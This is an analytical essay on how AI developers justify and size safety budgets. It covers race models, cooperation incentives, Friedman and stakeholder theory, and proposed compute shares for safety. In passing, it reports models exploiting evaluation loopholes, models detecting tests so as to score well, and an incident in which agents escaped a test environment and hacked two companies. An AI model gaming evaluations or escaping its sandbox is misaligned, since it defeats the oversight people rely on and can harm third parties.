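Testing models before release could in theory fill the gap, but Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that reliable testing had become harder, partly because models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Outside evaluators with good access may help. But even customers with perfect information would pay only for their own safety. A bank, for example, would have little commercial reason to pay more for a model that was less likely to help a terrorist.

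### Races in which delay loses the market

Safety work takes time as well as money, and a developer that falls behind in a race may lose its customers and investors.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The assumptions are as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between zero and some maximum.
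- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow the team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team scores 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

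The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). The second team could win by taking fewer precautions, but this is worthwhile only if its chance of a safe win, s₂, is greater than what it would score by losing, which is (1 − e)s₁. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. At that point the teams are level, so s₁ − s₂ = Δ, and s₂ = (1 − e)s₁. Together these give

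s₁ = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.8, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. The teams' abilities are the same in both cases, and the leader takes more risk only because the second team is more desperate to stop it from winning.

Extra competitors also increase the danger. When each of n teams knows only its own capability, a team's equilibrium safety level is s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e), again up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of about 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four. If that team wins, the chance of disaster is one third with one rival and two thirds with four.

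*Racing to the Precipice* shows that information about rivals' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 4, the chance of disaster is about 8 percent if each knows only its own capability and about 23 percent if they also know each other's. A strong team that doesn't know its rival's capability can assume that it is probably well ahead, so it takes full precautions. If it knows the rival is close behind, it cuts precautions. This is a reason to be careful about telling developers how near their competitors are, though it doesn't apply to information about whether competitors are keeping a safety agreement.

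#### How well does the model fit?

Real developers can usually survive coming second, because several of them sell AI models at the same time and release better ones every few months. A safer product may also win customers, whereas in the race model precautions only slow a team down. The race model fits best if AI that builds better AI would give the first company to develop it a permanent lead. Trout argues that it hardly matters whether this is true, because the people in charge appear to believe it and will act accordingly.

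A developer that sincerely thinks its rivals are reckless has high enmity in this sense, even if it doesn't dislike them, because it expects something terrible if they win. The mixed justification can therefore make a race worse. Mowshowitz reports that the critic Nathan Calvin objected to an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and that Amodei agreed it could have been handled better. Amodei has since written that the Race to the Top still works from behind, though less powerfully. If Anthropic's leaders believe this, they have less reason to cut corners to stay ahead.

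Developers in a race can also make mistakes without being greedy. Trout mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning groups each decide independently whether something is safe enough to release. If five developers each have a 90 percent chance of correctly holding back a dangerous model, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will release it. Funding safety work out of public duty at each company would not solve this unless the companies also shared what they knew.

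### Can cooperation change the incentive?

Axios describes the slowdown problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In this invented example, two developers can each test their next model thoroughly or rush. The figures are the first developer's profits.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
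| Developer tests | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Developer rushes | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns more by rushing. The rival is in the same position, so both rush and earn $5 billion, when they could have earned $8 billion each.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that these payoffs can be changed. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, gain more when everyone cooperates, and lose more when nobody does. It also helps if they gain less by cheating and lose less when a rival cheats. Suppose customers or regulators punish a developer that rushes alone, so it earns $7 billion instead of $10 billion. Each developer would then prefer to test if it expected the other to test, and the remaining problem would be trust. If a developer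 that tested alone also earned $6 billion instead of $2 billion, it would prefer to test whatever its rival did.

They suggested correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems, opening AI development to more oversight and rewarding high safety standards. The argument is sound but incomplete, because someone has to provide the rewards and penalties. If a rival expects to win a permanent lead by rushing, a modest penalty will not deter it.

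#### Anthropic's call to pace the frontier

In 2026 Anthropic argued that any slowdown had to be industry-wide. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* reports that in June the company argued a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The company said it would slow or pause if other leading companies and governments agreed to the same conditions. At about the same time, OpenAI proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. By the end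 of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework of this kind.

Amodei set out a fuller plan in September. He wants developers to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on risks can keep up, without halting training altogether. An extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, he argues, could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. The plan has three steps:

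1. Developers accept embedded evaluators, who check whether each company is keeping its commitments. Anthropic committed to doing this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and deal with the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

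In the table's terms, the first step builds trust, and the second reduces what a company can gain by rushing alone. Altman and Musk backed the call within a day or so, but public support commits them to little while no agreement exists, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go.

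Anthropic later did slow down slightly on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any model that advances the frontier for research to improve later models.

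The race model allows for such a delay, since a leader can spend some of its lead on precautions. The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, that competition leaves a developer no choice, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have waited a year. The LessWrong post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* goes further and calls the case against a unilateral pause fundamentally wrong because it ignores many of the pause's possible effects. For example, a pause by a leading company might persuade governments that the danger was real. But nobody has tried such a pause, and a developer that guessed wrong about its effects could not easily recover its position.

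### The wrong kind of safety work

A developer can have a large safety budget and still neglect the worst risks. Suppose it faces two dangers, ordinary errors and a rare catastrophe, and spending $k million on either leaves an expected loss of $100/k million from that danger. Society would want $10 million spent on each, which minimizes the sum of losses and safety spending. But the developer bears 81 percent of the losses from ordinary errors, because customers complain and leave, and only 4 percent of the losses from a catastrophe. To minimize its own costs, it spends √81 = $9 million on errors and √4 = $2 million on the catastrophe. Its total budget of $11 million is a little over half of what society would want, but its spending on the catastrophe is only a fifth of what it should be.

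Timing has a similar effect. If investors want a return of 30 percent a year, a reliability fix that earns $14 million next year is worth about $10.8 million now. A method that prevents $30 million of losses five years from now is worth about $8.1 million. If each costs $10 million, the developer will fund the fix and reject the method. Trout thinks this pressure is greatest for start-ups that are running out of money and must show fast growth to survive. Anthropic is no longer in that position.

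Profit should help to solve some problems, such as false answers from chatbots. These annoy customers and keep models out of high-stakes work, so a company that eliminated them would have a large advantage. Trout sees no comparable reward for preventing a disaster that may never happen. As evidence of neglect, he cites press reports of companies rushing dangerous-capability tests or running them after release, as well as OpenAI's decision to disband its Superalignment team. These individual cases don't show how much the industry spends on each type of work.

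Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question included biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". He infers that the experts consider catastrophic risks the most neglected. The result fits his explanation, but a small change in wording is weak evidence for it, and the experts answered without examining what anyone actually spends.

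#### Benchmarks that reward capability

Developers may also choose work that looks like safety but mostly follows from building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues used standard ability tests to give each of dozens of language models a single capability score, then measured how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Results on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge followed it closely. Results on some tests of social bias did not, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

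A developer could therefore train a larger model it had already planned and report the higher truthfulness score as progress on safety. The public may still benefit if larger models really are more truthful. But that improvement didn't require a safety budget, and safety money would do more good on problems that greater capability makes worse or does not change.

The models in that study are now very old. Newer models are better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the relationship between capability and safety scores harder to interpret. A more capable model might score better because it is safer, or because it can detect which responses the tests reward. If managers reward the score, a safety team has little incentive to find out which explanation is correct.

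### Reputation, survival and shared research

Reputation gives developers a reason to do more safety work than these arguments predict. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could make rivals spend more on safety without any agreement between them. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The effect is also limited to practices that outsiders can see.

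Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. Trout considers the institute an unusually effective case of self-regulation. When one plant owner's managers resisted, it helped force them out by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has a very long way to go before it could do anything similar. The nuclear industry also had a regulator that could revoke licences, and the owners organised themselves only after the accident.

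Founders have a more personal reason for caution, since they too would die if humanity went extinct. Outside investors would also find it hard to force Anthropic's seven founders to cut safety work, because the founders' joint company holds, according to Anthropic, 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

But self-preservation justifies only a small part of the cost. If a $100 million project would reduce the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, and a company's seven founders would each pay $10 billion to avoid certain death, the project is worth $1 million to each of them, or $7 million in total. If the world's 8 billion people would each pay just $100,000 for their lives, the project is worth $80 billion to humanity. Founders who approve it are therefore acting mainly for other people. Those who think a rival is more likely to cause extinction could even conclude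 that the best way to survive is to develop AI faster.

Shared research most directly addresses the problem of developers copying each other's work. If the five developers in the earlier example split the $10 million cost of the detection method, each would pay $2 million and gain $4 million. A developer that refused to contribute would do even better, as long as the others published the results. The group could restrict the method to members, but then the developers most in need of it might never use it. Insurers could also require their clients to fund joint research. Any such arrangement would tend to favour methods that save its members money, so it would still do too little about harm to outsiders.

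## Do developers owe the public safety work, whatever it earns?

The case for a public duty starts with people outside the company whom it has little commercial reason to protect. A developer may owe them safety work because it creates the risk, because they never agreed to bear that risk, because it knows things that nobody else knows, or because it promised to do the work. These arguments support different kinds of spending, and a developer could accept one and reject the others.

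### Creating a risk

The most familiar argument has three premises:

1. People may not put others in danger without a good enough justification.
2. Building and releasing a frontier model puts others in danger.
3. No justification is good enough if the developer skips reasonable precautions.

It follows that the developer must pay for those precautions, even if they earn nothing.

The evidence that frontier models put people in danger is mostly expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three anonymous rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra measures against AI risks. Catastrophes included events causing more than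 a million deaths, but also those causing financial losses above $100 billion, a much lower threshold. Nobody can check the estimate against a record of past catastrophes. But the argument depends only on a serious possibility of harm, and Anthropic itself has told investors that such a possibility exists.

People disagree more about what makes a justification good enough. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions. He accepts that other considerations can override this right, since otherwise nobody could drive a car in a town where someone else lives. He then looks for a rule that identifies the exceptions.

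Hansson would allow a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking", one that benefits each person exposed and gives her a fair share of the advantages. He rejects the standard test in risk analysis, which permits a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total expected harm, because it lets one person's gain justify another's danger. A polluting factory might enrich a whole country while its neighbours bear all of the damage to health. Requiring each individual risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because it would rule out car journeys that endanger pedestrians without benefiting them. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. One person may drive past another's house if the other may do the same, and people may live near factories that make each other's goods. He also requires a fair share of the advantages because exchange alone could still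 put nearly all of the danger on a lower class of workers who gained very little from it.

A farmer who has never used a chatbot could die from a virus that somebody engineered with a model's help. Under standard risk analysis, the developer could justify the risk to her by counting the hours its subscribers save. Under Hansson's rule, it would have to show that she gets a fair share of the benefits, perhaps through cheaper medicine. The developer has this duty to bystanders as well as users, and the duty is a reason to run dangerous-capability evaluations, build safeguards and secure model weights.

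Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it doesn't specify what a fair share is or which risks are too small to matter. He sees no principled way for a theory of rights to set a minimum probability. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that the rights of the people who impose risks count too. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) proposes judging a risk partly by how normal the harm would be. Roughly, a harm is more normal the less special explanation it would need if it happened. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked two companies, another escape would need little special explanation, even if it remained unlikely. On this view, a developer's duty to take precautions grows when it learns that a failure is an ordinary result of how its systems work.

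### Risks that nobody agreed to

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks whether to jump a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Häggström argued that Sam Altman had an even stronger obligation to show restraint than the driver, because much more was at stake and Altman had asked almost none of the world's 8 billion people.

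This argument has a moral premise, that it is wrong to gamble with people's lives without their agreement, and a factual one, that most people at risk from AI have had no chance to refuse. A developer must therefore get their agreement or protect them well enough that it is no longer gambling. Users have agreed to some risks, such as wrong answers, but hardly to risks that nobody described to them. Bystanders have agreed to none, so the argument applies most strongly to them.

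A developer can't ask everyone on Earth for consent the way a hospital can ask each patient. Häggström notes that technological progress would stop if each person had a veto. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he saw no sign of either in 2025. A developer can pay for the information voters would need in such elections, so the duty supports publishing evaluation results and giving outside testers enough access to confirm them.

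Future people can't vote, and including them can greatly increase the number of expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The total rises to 10 billion if the calculation includes the 10¹⁶ people who might live on this planet in the future, a conservative estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Häggström is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by vast numbers, and he thinks the case for caution doesn't need future generations, because the danger to people now alive is reason enough.

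It is also unclear whether a developer can wrong people who never exist. Hansson's rule plausibly protects children who will be born into a damaged world, but it is harder to apply to people who would never be born if humanity died out. Whatever the answer, a developer can still owe future people some work on lasting harms, such as an extreme concentration of power.

### Knowledge and promises

A developer may also have duties concerning risks it did not create. Someone who can prevent serious harm without great sacrifice ought to do so if nobody else can. Only frontier developers have full access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones, so they should study those models for dangers and warn others about what they find. Anthropic justifies building frontier models by arguing that safety researchers need them, and that argument also increases what it owes once it has them.

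The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks. They held developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for addressing those risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The result therefore partly reflects the experts' moral opinions, which can't settle what anyone should do. It is more useful as evidence that developers can prevent harm, which is the factual premise of the argument.

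This duty extends to anyone the knowledge could protect, including people who use a rival's model. It is a reason to fund interpretability research, work on detecting concealed objectives, and the staff time needed to explain dangerous findings to governments.

The argument from promises is narrower. A company that knowingly invites people to rely on its word, and knows that they are doing so, owes them what it promised unless they release it or something more important takes priority. When OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to alignment, a researcher might have turned down another job to work there. A government that believed the Seoul commitments might have put off passing a law. If a government relied on a developer's promise, its public has a claim too.

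A promise can specify how much safety work a developer owes, which the other arguments can't. But a company that promises nothing owes nothing on this ground. If promises were the only source of duty, developers would have a reason to say as little as possible about safety.

### Friedman's case against spending other people's money

The best-known argument against such a duty is in the economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). Friedman argues that a corporate executive works for the owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the rules of society. In his view, an executive who gives up profit for a social purpose is spending shareholders' money if returns fall, customers' money if prices rise, and employees' money if wages fall. He compares this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, when nobody elected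 the executive to do either. One of his examples, a company that reduces pollution by more than its own interests or the law require, is very close to AI safety.

Friedman also doubted that executives would know how to spend the money, since someone who is good at running a company may not know how to reduce inflation. This objection doesn't fit frontier developers well, since their researchers know more about the dangers of their models than almost anyone in government.

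Friedman's argument also depends on what the owners want. He accepted that people might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and that its manager should pursue that purpose. Anthropic is somewhere between such a corporation and an ordinary company, because its directors must balance a public benefit against profit. It told investors this before they bought shares, so anyone who wanted only profit could have invested elsewhere. The complaint that executives are spending shareholders' money without permission is therefore much weaker against Anthropic than against a conventional company such as Meta.

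A more basic problem with the tax comparison is that it treats safety spending as a gift to society. If a developer skips a test to save $10 million and a bystander dies as a result, the developer saved that money by exposing her to a risk she never agreed to, and nobody elected the executive who made the decision. Friedman wrote that in an ideal market "no individual can coerce any other" and anyone who doesn't benefit can stay out, but the victim of an engineered virus had no way to stay out.

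Friedman would probably have replied that legislators should decide how much risk to allow, just as they decide how much pollution to allow from products people want. That is a good answer once legislators have decided, but until then it leaves bystanders to bear whatever risk companies find profitable.

### The stakeholder reply

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman holds that managers must take account of all stakeholders, meaning everyone with a legitimate interest who can affect the company or be affected by it, including shareholders. Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004) wrote *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”* in response to two later defenders of shareholder value, but most of their reply also applies to Friedman. They argue that shareholders' rights are limited and can't justify restricting other people's freedom without their consent. They also deny that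 a manager can separate business from ethics. In their view, managers who believe their only duty is to make money for shareholders will find it easier to excuse harm to everybody else.

Critics object that a manager with several aims can't govern a company. Freeman and colleagues answer that a single aim only appears simpler, because managers still have to use their judgement. For example, it is often unclear how hiring a new director of human resources will affect Friday's share price.

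In much of their reply, they assume that a good manager can bring stakeholders' interests together. They warn that stakeholders whom a company treats badly will leave or ask politicians to intervene. The warning is sensible for customers and employees, but it is a version of the commercial case. It does little for a person who doesn't yet know that a model will harm her, because she has no relationship with the company to leave. The claim that shareholders' rights are limited does protect her, and it is much closer to Hansson's argument than to management advice.

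Freeman and colleagues also want the parties to a deal to pay for its safeguards themselves, without passing the cost to outsiders. A developer and its customers both gain from the sale of a model, so on this principle they should fund the test for biological weapons through lower profits or higher prices. Friedman would call the higher prices a tax on customers, but customers, unlike the people at risk, can opt out by buying a different model.

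### Do Friedman's own limits require safety work?

Friedman required executives to obey society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and to compete "without deception or fraud", even when breaking these rules would be more profitable. These limits already require some safety spending.

According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can be stricter than what is common in an industry. Voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may therefore carry legal weight. An executive who followed Friedman would have to fund whatever precautions a court would consider reasonable. A later section examines how well courts can enforce such duties.

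Ethical custom is harder to interpret. *Part 4* of an online textbook from Boise State University argues that once Friedman accepts this limit, most of his disagreement with his critics is about what ethics requires. If custom requires companies to consider everyone they affect, Friedman and Freeman agree. But Friedman can't have understood custom that broadly, or he would not have objected to voluntary spending on pollution. He probably meant a minimum that nearly everyone accepts. Nearly everyone would condemn a company for selling a car it knew had faulty brakes. By the same standard, a developer shouldn't release a model without fixing a serious danger that its own tests have found, if the fix is cheap. Custom probably doesn't require years of basic research into concealed objectives.

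The ban on deception is the clearest of Friedman's limits. If a developer attracts customers by telling them that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, it has to run the tests or stop making the claim. Even a company that accepts everything Friedman wrote is therefore bound by some of its promises about safety.

### Can a duty guide a budget?

Friedman asked how much cost an executive may impose for a social purpose, and what the executive's appropriate share would be. Apart from the argument from promises, none of the arguments for a duty gives a figure. The commercial case isn't very precise either, since two honest managers can defend budgets that differ by half. A duty can also set a condition instead of an amount. If a developer must test every model for biological danger before release, and it releases four models a year at $10 million per test, it needs $40 million a year.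 But it still has to decide how thorough the tests should be, and there is no natural place to stop, because another month of testing might always find something. The objection that a duty doesn't settle the amount is therefore partly right, and a company that accepts the duty also needs a method for choosing one, which the next section discusses.

A company can easily satisfy a duty that only it interprets. Anthropic's Chris Olah acknowledged this problem in a speech at the Vatican, published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). He said that every frontier lab, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, however sincere its people are, which makes critics without those incentives enormously important. *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* (Ramos, 2026) goes further, concluding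 that democracies can't leave the defence of their values to private companies.

Both show that a developer's own word is poor evidence that it has done its duty, but neither shows that developers have no duty. A developer that takes Olah's point seriously has a reason to spend part of its safety budget on outside evaluators and to let them publish conclusions it dislikes. It could still choose friendly evaluators or withhold the most informative evidence, so voluntary checks only partly solve the problem.

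#### Is safety the government's job?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases an international obligation to regulate AI on the right to life. If governments have this obligation, a developer might conclude that it only has to follow the rules they make.

But two parties can be responsible for the same risk. A builder has to use sound materials even in a city with excellent building inspectors. Developers also tend to learn about a new danger before any official does, because they run the first tests. And governments sometimes withdraw oversight. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that as federal regulation is rolled back, more of the responsibility falls on the businesses that use AI. The post is largely about those businesses' legal, financial and reputational risks, but the moral point is similar, because bystanders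 need developers to protect them more when the state does less.

Friedman anticipated the argument that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He replied that people who make this argument have failed to persuade a majority and are trying to get their way undemocratically. His objection is serious when a developer makes a choice on everyone's behalf, for example by withholding a model that could speed up medical research. It is weak against ordinary precautions, because a company doesn't need a vote to test its own product or secure its own model weights.

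#### Might the duty forbid building the system?

If imposing a risk without consent is wrong, a larger safety budget may not make it right. Häggström put the risk of extinction from AI in double-digit percentages, far above what he considered tolerable, and argued that developers have the burden of showing that it is small. He didn't think their tests could show this. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use, and testers can't trust a test of whether a model is dangerous unless they already know that the model isn't deceiving them.

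Others accept more risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would tolerate a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, because humanity faces other dangers that AI might help it survive. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

The releases so far have not caused a catastrophe, but this doesn't prove they were justified. Hansson considers an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge that has a 50 percent chance of collapsing under a heavy load. If the bridge happens to hold, she still made the wrong decision. Similarly, whether a release was justified depends on whether developers had good reason at the time to think the risk was small.

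Some people accept that developers should not build the most powerful systems yet. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out how governments could enforce such a ban, potentially for decades. It concedes that a ban would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

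The philosopher Endörfer argues that outright bans on very beneficial but risky activities often give up too much to be justified, and that compensating people harmed by those activities is likely to be an important part of any compromise. Compensation works well for accidents that a company can pay for, but not for extinction, Häggström's main concern, because nobody would be left to compensate.

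The duty may still hold even if it would forbid the developer's business. If the risk really is in double-digit percentages, the developer may owe it to the public to stop. But it has a duty to spend on safety whether or not it should stop. A drunk driver still has to brake for pedestrians, and a developer that shouldn't be building a system still has to test it and secure its weights while it continues.

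### What duty can justify that profit cannot

A duty can justify work on harms that nobody can trace. Hansson describes a chemical that gives five of 1,000 exposed people a cancer almost unknown elsewhere, so the cause is obvious. Another chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10 to 10.5 percent. It also causes five cases, but the increase is indistinguishable from chance, so nobody can identify the victims or even show that there are any. Hansson thinks ignoring such effects is untenable.

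Doctors who rely on AI may lose some of their skills, and a few more patients might die each year as a result. No one would know which deaths were due to this, so the developer would lose nothing by not studying the problem. If the developer has a duty of care to people because it puts them at risk, it should pay for the study anyway.

Profit also gives a developer little reason to look for results it would rather not find. A test that could delay a release for six months is a bad investment for a company that could skip it without consequences, even though it may be the most valuable test for the people at risk.

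The best example is publishing a safety method that rivals can use. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most of the tasks it wants developers to take on require research and scarce compute, so sharing information could save the whole industry from repeating work. But most of that saving goes to other developers, not the one that shares. Suppose a developer has already paid for a method that detects concealed objectives, and would make an extra $3 million in sales if no other company had it. Publishing the method would lose those sales, so a company interested only in profit would keep it secret unless the publicity was worth more.

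The duty to take care with one's own risks doesn't clearly require publication either, because a rival's model is the rival's responsibility. The argument from knowledge does, because the developer can prevent serious harm for $3 million and nobody else has the method. This argument also limits what the developer should publish. If its researchers discover a way to get past the safeguards on every major model, publishing the details would help attackers first, so they should tell the other developers privately and give them time to fix their safeguards.

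## How large should the budget be under each justification?

The commercial case leads to a return rule: a developer keeps spending on safety until the next dollar brings back less than a dollar. A public duty more often leads to a risk ceiling: the developer keeps spending until the danger falls below a set level. A promise, and sometimes the mixed justification, leads to a fixed share of a larger total, such as the R&D budget. The same developer facing the same danger could set a budget of $10 million under one rule and $500 million under another.

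### How each rule works

To apply the return rule, managers estimate what each proposed safety project would earn or save, rank the projects, and fund them until the next one would lose money. In the earlier example, where the firm's expected loss was $100/k million after it spent $k million, they would stop at $10 million. A government could follow the same procedure but count everyone's losses, which raised the best budget to $20 million in the version where outsiders bore three quarters of the harm. This ordinary cost-benefit analysis is one way to put a number on a public duty, but Hansson rejected it because it lets a large gain for some people justify a danger to others.

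A developer that sets a risk ceiling decides how much risk to the public it will accept, then spends whatever is needed to stay below it. In an earlier example, a safety budget of $10 million left a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that would do $80 billion of damage, and doubling the budget halved the chance. A developer that accepted no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance would have to spend $50 million, and one that accepted no more than 1 in 100,000 would have to spend $500 million. The calculation ignores profit, which suits the view that a bystander's claim to protection is just as strong when protecting her loses money. The Seoul commitments, with their risk thresholds, are a rule of this type. If the developer can't afford to get the risk low enough, it has to keep the model off the market.

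Once the risk is below the ceiling, though, the developer has no reason to reduce it further, even if a $1,000 fix would halve it. Nuclear regulators long avoided this problem by requiring radiation doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable", which made operators keep making cheap improvements. In POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026), the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defended dropping that principle, arguing that graded dose thresholds are clearer than vague expectations. AI developers would face a similar choice between clarity and continual improvement, but no instrument measures the chance of a catastrophe the way a dosimeter measures radiation.

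Giving safety work a fixed share of resources is attractive mainly because the developer doesn't have to estimate returns or risk. A fixed share follows most directly from a promise, such as OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute. It also appeals to developers that cite both commercial returns and public duty, because the safety budget grows with the business. But this mixed justification doesn't determine what the share should be, and a developer can use it to defend cutting the share when a rival catches up. A developer could keep the share steady more easily if its rivals had accepted the same one.

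### Budgets that follow from required tests

A developer can also base its evaluation budget on the tests it must run before release. Suppose it releases six models a year and spends $2 million screening each for dangerous abilities, $15 million on a fuller evaluation of any model that fails the screening, and $60 million on safeguards for any model that fails both. In a year when every model passes the screening, it spends $12 million. If two models fail the screening and one of them also fails the fuller evaluation, it spends $102 million.

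The company therefore can't know its evaluation budget in January, so it must either hold a reserve or be willing to delay releases until it finds the money. It would also save $75 million if its screening test overlooked the most dangerous model. This gives it an incentive to choose a weak test, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose the tests.

Any of the justifications can support required tests, but a budget based on those tests pays for very little basic research, because no release depends on learning how to detect concealed objectives in some future model. A developer that budgets this way still needs another rule for how much to spend on safety research.

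### Which shares have people proposed?

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D spending, as Gan recounts. They were responding to a large imbalance and estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety (quoted in Growiec and Prettner's 2025 *The Economics of p(doom)*). The one-third target is best understood as a statement of priorities, since it isn't based on any estimate of what the money would achieve. "Ethical use" could also include work on privacy or bias, so a developer could meet the target while spending much less than a third of its R&D budget on safety research.

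A more recent proposal is ptd's (2026) *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November. It calls for developers to commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many ability tests into one score. The share would then rise as models improved. The 25 percent figure comes from a claim that safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and is the midpoint of that range.

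For evidence, ptd links to a document in a US Department of Energy archive and to a summary of reactor vendors' answers to a European questionnaire, citing Hitachi's answer. One vendor's answer is weak evidence for a claim about nuclear plants in general, so it is safer to treat the range as a rough estimate. Even if the range is right, it concerns capital costs, which are the costs of building a plant. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be safeguards and security as a share of the whole cost of a system, not safety research as a share of compute.

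The threshold of 205 appears to come from comparing damage. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and that from the 2026 Binance hack, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. If danger doubles with every five points, a model that scores 205 is 2^(36/5), or about 147, times as dangerous, and a similar attack would do $440 billion to $880 billion of damage, about as much as Chernobyl. But five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, not in damage, and ptd concedes that the assumption is heavily simplified. Two industries that can cause equally bad disasters also don't necessarily need the same safety share, because the best share depends on how much of the danger the money would remove.

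ptd doesn't think 25 percent would be enough. The proposal is for something companies might actually accept, as a precedent for stricter limits later.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has published much more demanding plans. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the US government might require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety work, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research and everything else. The main purpose is to slow capability progress, and the safety requirement is partly a way to make good use of compute that companies could no longer use to build stronger models.

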